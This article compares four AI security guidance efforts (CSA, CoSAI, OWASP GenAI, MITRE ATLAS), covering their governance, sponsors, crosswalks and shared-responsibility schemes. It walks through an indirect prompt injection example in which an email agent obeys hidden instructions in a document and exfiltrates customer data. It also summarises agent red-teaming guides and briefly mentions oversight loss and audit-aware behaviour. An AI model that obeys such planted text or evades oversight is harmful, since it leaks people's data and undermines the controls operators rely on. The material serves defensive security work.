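# The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative compared with CoSAI, the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS

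## Who runs the four efforts and what each produces

Four bodies outside government write much of the guidance that companies use to secure AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI. It began its AI work under the name AI Safety Initiative. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an open project sponsored by technology companies. The OWASP GenAI Security Project belongs to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that software developers know mostly for its ranked lists of common weaknesses. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

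None of the four efforts can require anyone to follow its guidance, and they write for different readers. An auditor wants a list of safeguards to check, a developer may only have time for the ten worst risks, and a security analyst wants to know what attackers do. The four also differ in who funds them and who gets a vote.

### The Cloud Security Alliance

Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive, launched the organisation in 2009. It became known for the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards for cloud services, and for a public registry that holds more than 3,400 assessments of cloud providers, according to CSA's *AI Safety Initiative* page.

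In July 2023, CSA appointed Caleb Sima, a security entrepreneur, to chair its new AI Safety Initiative. It announced the launch on 12 December, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). Working groups on technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and organisational responsibilities had already started to meet, and CSA said more than 1,500 experts were taking part. It planned to start with generative AI and to design safeguards that would also prepare companies for much more powerful systems.

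People from all five partner companies sit on the initiative's Executive Leadership Council, along with an official from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The council sets the strategic direction, while documents go through a separate approval process described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026). A working group of volunteers agrees on a proposal, and CSA's advisory groups approve the plan. The volunteers then draft for four to twelve months, the public comments, and CSA's research staff give the final approval. The whole process takes between eight months and two years. CSA looks for sponsors during peer review, when a draft already exists, which limits how much a sponsor can change the text. Corporate members can be involved earlier, because CSA may ask them to review the proposal.

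The main product is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a free spreadsheet of control objectives, which are statements of what a safeguard must achieve that an auditor can check. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced version 1.0 on 10 July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. In *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, CSA's chief technology officer, Daniele Catteddu (2025), described each control's five labels: its type, who owns it, which layer of the technology it concerns, which stage of the system's life it applies to, and which threat it counters. The ownership label is probably the most useful in practice. CSA wrote the matrix for five roles: the model provider, the cloud provider, the application provider, the "orchestrated service provider" that runs a platform between model and application, and the customer. A firm that only rents a chatbot can therefore pick out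 the controls it is responsible for.

Version 1.1 followed in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*), and the accompanying questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, has 320 questions. Companies use the AI-CAIQ to assess themselves or their suppliers, and a completed one can go into CSA's registry under its assurance programme, STAR for AI. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists the Model Security domain as new in version 1.1, but Bregkou dates it to version 1.0.

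Most of the matrix comes from cloud security. The AICM contains the entire current Cloud Controls Matrix, with one domain renamed and one added. The added domain, Model Security, has 13 controls on matters such as poisoned models and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In CSA's comparison of the AICM with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, 104 of the AICM's 247 controls have no counterpart in AIUC-1, and 97 of those concern ordinary company security, such as locked buildings, staff vetting and business continuity. A company that already follows CSA's cloud matrix can conveniently extend what it has, but one that wants only the AI controls has to pick them out.

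On 23 March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation, a charity under US tax law that works only on AI security and safety, and called it the "next evolution" of the AI Safety Initiative. The foundation took on the AICM, STAR for AI and CSA's AI training certificates, and added plans to monitor AI agents in use. Its independence from CSA is somewhat unclear. The foundation's website describes it in a single sentence as both independent and an initiative of CSA, while Reavis (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, called it CSA's "501(c)3 arm", a reference to the tax code. "Arm" seems more accurate, because CSA executives lead foundation projects and the foundation's page still carries the AI Safety Initiative's name and councils.

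The foundation's money comes partly from security vendors. In August 2026 its top tier of funders, the "Vanguard members", were Qualys, Rubrik, Zscaler and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Cloud Security Alliance, *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members*, 2026). Rubrik is also the lead founding partner of the foundation's AI Resilience Center of Excellence, and Qualys worked with CSA on a report about managing vulnerabilities, which is Qualys's line of business.

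### The Coalition for Secure AI

CoSAI is younger and has a more formal constitution. More than a dozen technology companies announced it at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Its founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal, and its other founding sponsors were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. CoSAI's *OP Charter* explains that the founders created it because developers had to work from a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. They named CSA among the organisations they hoped to work with to avoid duplication.

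OASIS Open, a consortium for standards and open-source projects, hosts CoSAI. Under its rules for open projects (OASIS, 2022), each sponsor may appoint one voting member to the Project Governing Board. Contributors get at least one expert seat, which the technical committee fills by election or appointment. The sponsors, which are paying companies, can therefore hold nearly all the seats. The board has the final vote on releases, appoints the maintainers who edit the project's files, and decides whether to submit a document for approval as a formal standard. Anyone may contribute to the technical work free of charge.

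A Technical Steering Committee directs CoSAI's day-to-day work. It advises the board, oversees releases and manages the workstreams, according to CoSAI's *J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic Elected* (2024). Rao and Srinivasan chair the committee, and David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco chair the board.

CoSAI divides its work into four workstreams:

- Software supply chain security: how to establish where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.
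- Preparing defenders: which investments security teams need as attackers and businesses take up AI.
- AI security risk governance: a taxonomy of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard.
- Secure design patterns for agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions through software tools.

CoSAI's first three workstreams date from its charter, and it added the one on agents later. Its Risk Map, a machine-readable catalogue of AI system components, risks, controls and responsible roles, is its closest equivalent to the AICM. CoSAI publishes its documents and data under a Creative Commons licence and its code under the Apache licence, both of which allow commercial reuse.

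### The OWASP GenAI Security Project

OWASP's effort began in 2023, when Steve Wilson, a software executive, started the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the main security risks of programs built on large language models. Volunteers then added a governance checklist, a guide to deepfake incidents and a guide to threats against AI agents. In March 2025, OWASP renamed the effort the GenAI Security Project and made it a flagship project (OWASP, 2025), a status that requires a vote of OWASP's Global Board. At the time, it had more than 600 contributing experts from over 130 companies.

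The OWASP Foundation, a US non-profit, provides the infrastructure, volunteers write the guidance, and companies pay for Gold or Silver sponsorship. Sponsors and contributors overlap here too, and many of them sell AI security products. Wilson himself is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. On 2 September 2026 OWASP (2026) reported that the project had passed 30,000 members, but these are LinkedIn members, so the figure is a better measure of the project's audience than of its workforce.

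The 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10, which OWASP presented in the same announcement, rests on better evidence than earlier editions, which recorded the risks practitioners considered most serious. This time, the project also tested the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, said expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on Excessive Agency, now third on the list. Excessive Agency means that an AI system has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Testing against incidents limits vendors' influence on a ranking they help to write, although incident data has its own biases because companies report only the failures they notice and are willing to admit.

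OWASP runs a second AI security project, the AI Exchange, which people easily confuse with the first. The GenAI Security Project publishes short ranked lists and practical guides for people who build and defend applications. The AI Exchange is a single long catalogue of threats and controls for all kinds of AI, including older, non-generative systems. Contributors also bring its text into formal standards work.

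### MITRE ATLAS

In 2020 MITRE and Microsoft, with several other companies, published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE later renamed ATLAS. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as gaining initial access, and a technique is a way to reach that goal. Case studies show how the techniques combine in real incidents or researchers' demonstrations.

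MITRE grades each ATLAS technique by the evidence for it, as feasible (researchers have shown that it can work), demonstrated (a red team or researcher has made it work on a realistic system) or realized (an attacker has used it in the wild). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a newer filter on the website that lets defenders sort techniques by this maturity grade. None of the other three products has an equivalent grade on each entry. The grade is useful for a company that has to choose between guarding against recent real attacks and guarding against attacks shown only in research.

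Companies take part through the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre with corporate members. In 2024 the centre set up the Secure AI project so that members could help expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for the phase that ended in April 2026. These include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Fortinet, but also five banks and a hospital company, so organisations that mainly defend their own systems have a larger part here than among CoSAI's founders. Secure AI helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies, many of them about language models and agents. ATLAS now holds well over a hundred techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE maintains the knowledge base and updates it monthly. Outsiders can propose entries through the website, and no sponsor has a formal vote on the contents.

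### What "safety" means in the AI Safety Initiative

CSA has mostly used "safety" to mean something closer to security and compliance. In AI research, the word often refers to the danger that a system will act against its operators' intentions, even without an attacker. Catteddu listed nine threat categories for the AICM: model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, service failures, insecure supply chains, insecure apps and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. He also named "meaningful human oversight" as one of five attributes of a trustworthy AI service, but none of the nine categories covers a system that escapes that oversight.

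The Catastrophic Risk Annex is CSA's attempt to fill that gap. CSA mentioned it at the foundation's launch in March 2026 and announced it in full on 29 April in the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). The annex, which Coefficient Giving supports, will extend the AICM to loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other large, irreversible harms. As in its other work, CSA turns these concerns into things an auditor can test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gives examples such as checking that nobody can bypass a required human approval, and that kill switches and rollback work under pressure. These tests examine the restraints around a model, but they give much less assurance about what the model would do if the restraints failed, or whether it behaves differently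 when it can tell it is being audited.

For now the Annex is a plan and a group of experts. According to CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the project began in June 2026, will run pilot audits in 2027 and should finish in December 2027. Catteddu and John Yeoh, CSA's chief scientific officer, lead it. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) opened the expert group to qualified specialists and members of the foundation's advisory committee, and made the AI Resilience Center of Excellence a stakeholder. Rubrik co-founded that centre, so a vendor has at least an indirect connection to a project the foundation describes as non-commercial.

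The other three efforts cover parts of this ground, and OWASP comes closest. Its Excessive Agency entry concerns the damage a system with more capabilities than it needs can do, whether it malfunctions or someone tricks it, and its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications has an entry on rogue agents. Both concern failures in a company's own applications, though, and don't extend to society-wide catastrophe. ATLAS catalogues adversaries, and Cunningham and Dotter treat reduced human oversight as an opening for attackers, so agents that go wrong without an attacker are largely outside its scope. CoSAI's founders limited the charter to security risks, excluded misinformation, bias and other questions of content safety, and did not mention loss of human oversight. The later workstream on agents may well deal with human control as a matter of secure design, but none of CoSAI's four workstreams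 is a counterpart to the Annex.

The main products differ as follows.

| Product | Unit of content | Main user | Who approves changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Control objective | Compliance teams, auditors and buyers | CSA research staff, after public review |
| CoSAI Risk Map and papers | Linked risks, controls and components; design guidance | Security engineers and architects | Governing board, which votes on releases |
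| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ranked risk | Application developers and security teams | Volunteer project leaders |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | Threat analysts and red teams | MITRE staff |

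## How the four frameworks describe the same attack and refer to each other

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer files and its email account. An attacker sends the company a document with instructions hidden in the text. The agent reads the document, follows the instructions and emails customer data to the attacker. All four efforts cover this attack, and each spreads it over several entries. These are the closest ones for each stage:

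| Stage | OWASP Top 10s | MITRE ATLAS | CoSAI Risk Map | CSA AICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads hidden instructions | Prompt Injection (LLM01); Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Risk: Prompt Injection. Control: Input Validation and Sanitization | Prompt injection control (AIS-15) |
| It uses a tool for the attacker | Excessive Agency (LLM03); Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Risk: Rogue Actions. Controls: Agent Permissions, Agent User Control | Least privilege (IAM-05) |
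| Private data leaves | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Risk: Sensitive Data Disclosure. Control: Output Validation and Sanitization | Sensitive data transfer (DSP-10) |

### What each catalogue adds

OWASP gives developers a description of the weakness, some attack scenarios and the usual fixes. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* defines Prompt Injection as untrusted input altering a model's instructions, either directly or through content the model retrieves. OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents covers much of the same material in terms of how the agent behaves. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an independent guide, pairs that list's Agent Goal Hijack entry with Prompt Injection.

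According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the 2026 ranking and incident data about 25%, and Prompt Injection stayed first even though clean public exploits are less frequent. It ranks first because every place where a model takes in untrusted text is open to it. That is a good reason to design against it, but the ranking doesn't show that it causes the most incidents, so a company that wants to know what attackers have done needs another source.

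MITRE ATLAS defines indirect prompt injection as an attack through data that the model takes in from a separate channel, such as a database or website. It lists the last stage of the attack as a separate technique, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The attacker gets the agent to write sensitive data into a tool's inputs, so that the data leaves as part of an action that seems legitimate, such as an email or an update to a customer record. This description is more useful to a security analyst than a general warning about leaks, because it shows that the evidence is in what the agent put into the email tool, even though the call itself will seem normal.

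The maturity grades don't show that attackers have carried out the whole chain. In MITRE's July 2026 data, indirect prompt injection and tool invocation are both "demonstrated", while PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the exfiltration technique as "realized", or used in real attacks. But MITRE's definition of the exfiltration technique also covers malicious tools, which can steal data without any hidden document. ATLAS also doesn't establish which of the companies behind an agent should have prevented the attack.

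The CoSAI Risk Map does more on that point. Its Agent Permissions control limits the tools an agent can use and the actions it can take, and CoSAI assigns it to the application developer and the agent platform provider. An agent acting for someone must also check that person's authority, because its own permissions are often broader. Agent User Control requires the user's approval before an agent changes data or acts on the user's behalf, which would give the user a chance to stop the email. Input Validation and Sanitization is assigned to four roles, which makes it easy for none of them to take responsibility for it. The Risk Map's entries also lack a test that an auditor could apply.

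The AICM fills that gap with AIS-15, its specific control for prompt injection. Bregkou lists AIS-15 among the safeguards that the AICM has and the AIUC-1 certification lacks. The other two AICM entries in the table come from CSA's cloud matrix. They are general requirements to restrict access and protect data in transfer, and a company could formally meet both without considering agents.

An AI-CAIQ question on prompt injection might require a supplier to explain how its agent separates its user's instructions from text in the documents it reads, and what evidence it has that this works (the wording is not CSA's). The evidence matters more, since almost any supplier can truthfully say it has a filter. The auditor would have to consult ATLAS to find out how attackers get past the filter.

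### Who maps to whom

A crosswalk, a table that links entries in one framework to entries in another, is meant to make that step easy. OWASP has done the most of this mapping. It announced that the 2026 LLM Top 10 maps its risks to NIST guidance, ATLAS, the Agentic Top 10 and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports mappings to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies. According to Cyber Security News, the AICM is one of them, so at least one published crosswalk links OWASP risks to CSA's controls.

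A few weeks later, OWASP released a larger effort, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, and companies can use it to find gaps in their coverage. The April 2026 documentation, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, included MAESTRO, CSA's method for finding threats to AI agents, and labelled 50 documented incidents with MAESTRO's layers. It did not include the AICM. OWASP has since added frameworks, but its summary of the September release names only NIST, ISO, ATLAS and the EU AI Act, so it is unclear how much of CSA's work the crosswalk now includes.

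On 16 September 2025, Google gave CoSAI the data behind its Secure AI Framework, including the Risk Map, as OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) describes. CoSAI's mappings came with this donation. Google had divided the controls between two roles, model creators and model consumers, so a company that supplies the platform an agent runs on had no separate role. CoSAI now uses eight roles. Coalition for Secure AI's *Secure AI Tooling* lists mappings from the Risk Map to ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's LLM Top 10 and STRIDE (Microsoft's scheme for sorting threats by type), but none to CSA's work.

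ATLAS is therefore the common reference point for OWASP and CoSAI. MITRE mostly links ATLAS to ATT&CK. It also cites OWASP's 2025 LLM Top 10 for a technique that runs up a victim's computing bill, but this citation doesn't map one framework to the other.

CSA's official mappings go somewhere else entirely. Virtualization Review reports CSA's count of six, which works if NIST's two documents count separately. Bregkou combines those two and gives the following figures for how much of the AICM each document covers:

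| Document | What it is | Controls fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | German criteria for auditing AI cloud services | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard for managing AI | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| AIUC-1 | Certification for AI agents | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| EU AI Act | Law | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | Voluntary risk guidance | 7% | 48% | 45% |

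Apart from NIST's guidance, every document here is either a law or something a company can be audited against. The AICM has no official mapping to OWASP or ATLAS. This suits its main readers, because compliance teams answer to regulators, customers and certifiers, and nobody issues a certificate for the OWASP Top 10. It is less convenient for a security team that starts from an attack and wants to know which controls would stop it.

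CSA has linked its work to OWASP's list less formally. Rempe (2025), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, matched each risk in the 2025 edition to advice from CSA's papers. For Excessive Agency, for example, she recommended pre-approved capabilities and human checkpoints. Her post appeared two months before the AICM, so it has no control numbers that an auditor could follow.

### Why a mapping does not prove equivalence

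CSA's percentages measure only how much of the AICM another document covers, so a high figure doesn't mean that a company using the AICM has met everything in that document. ISO 42001 at least partly covers 98% of the AICM's 247 controls, but a company could satisfy all 247 and still fail an ISO requirement that has no counterpart in the matrix. The same is true of the EU AI Act, where wrongly assuming compliance has more serious consequences.

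The 45% gap with NIST can also be misleading, because it comes from comparing a list of security controls with two documents about managing risk. NIST keeps its security controls in another publication, SP 800-53. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, an independent analysis of an earlier version of the AICM, compared the matrix with SP 800-53 and estimated average coverage at 74.4%. Most of the apparent disagreement between CSA and NIST seems to come from which NIST document is used in the comparison.

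Even good matches are usually partial. NIST's controls cover at least 85% of the requirement for only 37 of the 243 controls in that analysis, and between 65% and 84% for another 161. One NIST control can also match several AICM controls. Open Security Architecture links NIST's single control on least privilege to 11 of them, including IAM-05 from the example above. An organization could mark the NIST control as met after work that satisfies only three of the 11, and a simple crosswalk wouldn't show which three.

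References between the frameworks can also become wrong when one of them is renumbered. OWASP's 2026 edition changed the position of eight of the ten LLM risks and replaced System Prompt Leakage with Hidden Context Exposure. The Risk Map ties its Agent Permissions control to LLM06, which was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition but is Unbounded Consumption, or runaway use of computing resources, in the 2026 edition. Someone who looks up the Risk Map's number in the new list will therefore find the wrong risk, with no warning, because LLM06 still exists. Crosswalks should give the edition with every number, and software that reads them should reject a number without one.

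MITRE's changes disrupt existing references less. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The technique kept its number, AML.T0053, so old references still work, although the entry now covers more than plugins. The same update added exfiltration through agent tools as a technique, so mappings from before October 2025 lack the best ATLAS match for the last stage of the example.

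Mapping one framework to another takes judgment. CoSAI's contributors compared the descriptions of their risks and controls with the concepts in each outside framework, then checked the results against published research and the frameworks' own documents. CoSAI calls the result a "best-effort initial population", which is a reason not to treat it as settled. Agent User Control, the approval step that could have stopped the email, has no outside mapping. CSA released its *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025) for public comment and asked reviewers to check its accuracy and completeness. Public review will catch some errors, but requirements that are mapped to each other can still differ.

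### Two schemes for dividing responsibility

The clearest duplication between CSA and CoSAI concerns who must do what. The AICM has divided duties among five roles since July 2025. On 26 May 2026, CoSAI's governing board approved a scheme of its own, Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). It splits an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and names eight "personas", or kinds of actor. Most of its responsibility tables use only five parties, and these line up with CSA's roles almost exactly:

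| AICM role | Party in CoSAI's tables | Closest CoSAI personas |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | AI model provider | Model Provider |
| Cloud service provider | Cloud or platform provider | AI Platform Provider; AI Model Serving |
| Orchestrated service provider | Agentic provider | Agentic Platform and Framework Providers |
| Application provider | Application developer | Application Developer |
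| AI customer | End user or organisation | AI System Users; AI System Governance |
| No separate role | No separate party | Data Provider |

The CSA and CoSAI roles match least closely in the middle. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (AICM, 2025) defines an orchestrated service provider as a company that supplies both AI platforms and the layer that coordinates models, whereas CoSAI treats platforms and agent frameworks as separate businesses. Amazon Bedrock, which CoSAI lists as an AI platform, could be a cloud provider or an orchestrated service provider in CSA's terms, and perhaps both. CoSAI also separates the people who use an AI system from those who set the rules for it, while the AICM puts both under the customer.

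CoSAI works through an example similar to the one above, in which a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider must keep customers' systems apart so that the damage doesn't spread. The application developer is accountable for guardrails, input checks and limits on the data the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deploys the chatbot must classify its data, decide what the chatbot may see and have a plan for incidents.

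CSA's definitions imply much the same division of responsibility. The application provider is responsible for controls in the products it builds, the cloud provider for those in its cloud services, and the customer for those within its own organisation. In both schemes, most of the work of preventing this attack falls to whoever built the application, and the customer remains responsible for its own data. CSA gives instructions for each control, with a separate guide for each role, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). CoSAI organises its instructions by component instead, and its division of responsibility changes with how much of the system the customer runs.

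CoSAI's central rule, that every component should have exactly one accountable party, is a good one, but CoSAI doesn't quite follow it. One of its tables assigns accountability for each kind of text that reaches a model. For retrieved documents, where the hidden instructions enter in this example, the accountable party is the customer if it runs the system on rented infrastructure, and the application developer if the customer buys a finished product. If the customer builds on a managed platform, the table lists accountability as "Shared". The agent provider and the application developer also share accountability for an agent's behaviour at the two highest levels of autonomy. There may be no better option than sharing in either case, but these are the situations where companies are most likely to blame each other.

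CoSAI presents its framework as a complement to catalogues of controls, and names NIST's framework, ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act as documents to use with it. The AICM could in principle be used the same way, with CoSAI's framework setting out who is accountable and the AICM what they must do. But CoSAI's framework also includes evidence requirements, which bring it closer to CSA's work. Under these, for example, companies with highly autonomous agents should keep records of access reviews and test their kill switches monthly or after each deployment, and an auditor could check both. The framework has no counterpart to CSA's public registry, and it leaves the consequences of failure to contracts, regulation and company policy.

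CoSAI and CSA knew of each other's work. An early CoSAI proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, suggested collaborating with CSA on a model CSA had published in 2023. The finished framework cites that model and Microsoft's as the two it extends. It also cites a January 2026 CSA post on levels of agent autonomy, but not the AICM, which had been out for ten months. CSA released version 1.1 of the AICM a month later without an official mapping to CoSAI. A company whose contracts follow CoSAI's layers and whose suppliers answer CSA's questionnaire has to match the two sets of roles itself, and should probably start with the platform providers.

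## Shared contributors, sponsors and joint publications

CSA hasn't officially mapped the AICM to OWASP's lists or to ATLAS, but some CSA and OWASP volunteers write guidance together. The best example is CSA's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, which covers deliberately attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses (red teaming). It came out on 28 May 2025, six weeks before the first AICM.

### The joint red teaming guide

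The guide began as internal research at DistributedApps.ai, Ken Huang's company. Huang had also started the Cross Industry Effort on Agentic AI Top Threats, a public list of threats to agents that built on research by Vishwas Manral of the company Precize. He reworked the guide to test for those threats. A CSA working group on organisational responsibilities for AI and the OWASP AI Exchange then jointly adopted the guide, and more people from both bodies helped finish it (Huang, 2025, introduction).

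Huang was the guide's lead author and co-chaired the CSA working group that adopted it. This probably saved a lot of time, but it means CSA's adoption wasn't an independent judgment of the work. The main check came from about 50 other contributors and reviewers.

The guide's credits list six leads of the AI Exchange: Rob van der Veer, Aruneesh Salhotra, Behnaz Karimi, Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, Disesdi Susanna Cox and Rajiv Bahl. Karimi, Govindarajulu, Cox and Bahl are also listed among the contributors and reviewers, so the Exchange seems to have worked on the guide as well as lending its name. The GenAI Security Project was not a partner in the guide.

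The guide has 12 categories of test. They include whether an attacker can take over an agent's permissions, change its goals or corrupt its memory, whether one compromised agent can mislead others, and whether anyone can later trace what an agent did. For related subjects, Huang sent readers to the GenAI Security Project's red teaming guide for testing models in general, to MAESTRO for working out which threats matter, and to CSA's working group on controls for fixing what the tests find. A team that used the guide on the email agent from the earlier example could learn that a hidden instruction makes the agent leak customer data, but would have to look in the AICM or the CoSAI Risk Map for the remedy.

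CSA and the AI Exchange followed this up in June 2026 with *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a study of whether an existing tool can run the guide's tests. PyRIT is a Microsoft tool that sends a model hostile prompts, adapts them to the replies, scores the answers and keeps a log. The researchers chose it because it is open source and widely used by Microsoft and other model developers. They took their risk categories from AIVSS, another OWASP project, and noted that testers can also turn ATLAS techniques into PyRIT attacks.

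They found PyRIT good at long automated conversations, scoring and repeating tests after a model update. Its main weakness is that it doesn't run agents. It has no real tools or permissions to test, so any role or permission exists only in the conversation. With the email agent, PyRIT could show whether the model follows the hidden instructions, but not whether a permission check would stop the email. A good PyRIT result is therefore weak evidence that a working agent is safe. The researchers also found that PyRIT lacks an official library of attacks and is poor at following an agent's behaviour over long periods.

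Microsoft was a launch partner of CSA's AI Safety Initiative, and the 2025 guide lists it among CSA's "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors", so the study of Microsoft's tool PyRIT could have been too favorable. It doesn't seem to have been, because it discusses the tool's gaps openly. The test targets included GPT-4, which was more than three years old by then, so the study is more useful as a review of PyRIT than as evidence about current models.

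### MAESTRO

Huang had published MAESTRO, a threat modelling method, through CSA on 6 February 2025, almost four months before the red teaming guide. Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) reviewed six older methods, including Microsoft's STRIDE, and argued that all of them leave gaps when the system is an AI agent. For example, they barely address agents whose goals drift from their intended purpose or agents that collude.

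MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models: the AI models underneath.
2. Data operations: the databases and documents that the agent draws on.
3. Agent frameworks: the toolkits that developers use to build agents.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers and cloud services that run them.
5. Evaluation and observability: testing and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers.
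7. Agent ecosystem: the applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and each other.

With MAESTRO, a team goes through the layers one at a time, lists the threats in each, and considers how the layers affect one another. Huang put data theft from an agent's databases in layer 2, and goal manipulation and tool misuse in layer 7. The email attack involves all of these, so a team that only listed threats by layer could miss how they combine. Huang argues for MAESTRO by pointing to what the older methods leave out, which is a reasonable argument for trying something new. Showing that MAESTRO finds more real problems would take a trial in which teams used both it and the older methods.

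OWASP took up the method eleven weeks later, when its GenAI Security Project released the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). The guide uses MAESTRO to examine systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's summary doesn't mention MAESTRO and describes the guide as an application of OWASP's own taxonomy of agent threats. MAESTRO and the taxonomy are compatible, since a team can use MAESTRO's layers to work out where to look for the threats the taxonomy names. OWASP's crosswalk suggests that the organization was still using MAESTRO a year later.

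The MAESTRO byline lists Huang as a CSA Fellow, co-chair of CSA's AI safety working groups and chief executive of DistributedApps.ai. The red teaming guide also credits him on the CSA side, not among the AI Exchange's leads. His influence at OWASP is clearer from the work of his that OWASP has used than from any title.

Huang started the cross-industry threat list, MAESTRO and the red teaming guide, so any agreement between CSA and OWASP about the threats to agents partly reflects his views. Those views may well be right, but a company that finds the same threat in both bodies' guidance shouldn't count that as two independent opinions.

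### Other people and companies in more than one effort

Karimi, Govindarajulu, Cox and Bahl are the clearest other examples of people who have worked with both CSA and OWASP, although a credit on a joint document doesn't mean they hold a position at CSA. Individual contributors' links to CoSAI are harder to find. None of the four people who chair CoSAI's board and technical committee is credited in the guide.

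OWASP and ATLAS are connected through Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity backs the GenAI Security Project and says its research arm worked with MITRE on the first 14 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents. MITRE credited the company in its October 2025 release notes. The additions include finding out which tools an agent has, stealing passwords from its configuration, and exfiltrating data through its tools.

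Zenity profits when companies worry about attacks on agents, so it has an interest in how these attacks are described in ATLAS. It also studies the attacks as part of its business, and MITRE would have a hard time finding equally informed contributors who had no commercial interest. MITRE's control over the contents and its maturity grades give readers some protection against bias.

Microsoft is the most widely involved company across the four projects. It helped create ATLAS and is one of the 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for expanding it up to April 2026. It was also a launch partner of CSA's initiative and a founding premier sponsor of CoSAI.

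### What shared sponsors do and don't show

All five of the AI Safety Initiative's launch partners (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) became founding sponsors of CoSAI seven months later. These five are major model developers and cloud companies, while CoSAI's nine other founding sponsors included chipmakers, security firms and a payments company.

The same five companies have been able to influence both CSA and CoSAI from the start. Their formal influence is greater at CoSAI, where sponsors have votes. Because of this overlap, agreement between CSA and CoSAI on a question that matters to those companies, such as how much responsibility falls on the customer, is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

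Shared sponsors don't show that CSA and CoSAI coordinate their work. A large company can send different employees to each, and those employees may never discuss their work with each other. The same five companies had backed both bodies from the beginning, but this wasn't enough to prevent duplication, as CSA and CoSAI wrote separate schemes for dividing responsibility.

In its charter, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) committed to working with other organisations "wherever possible" to avoid duplication, and named CSA, the Open Source Security Foundation, the AI Alliance, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum as examples. It left individual working groups to arrange each collaboration and decide its scope. The clause has no deadline and doesn't require anyone to check for overlap before a new project starts.

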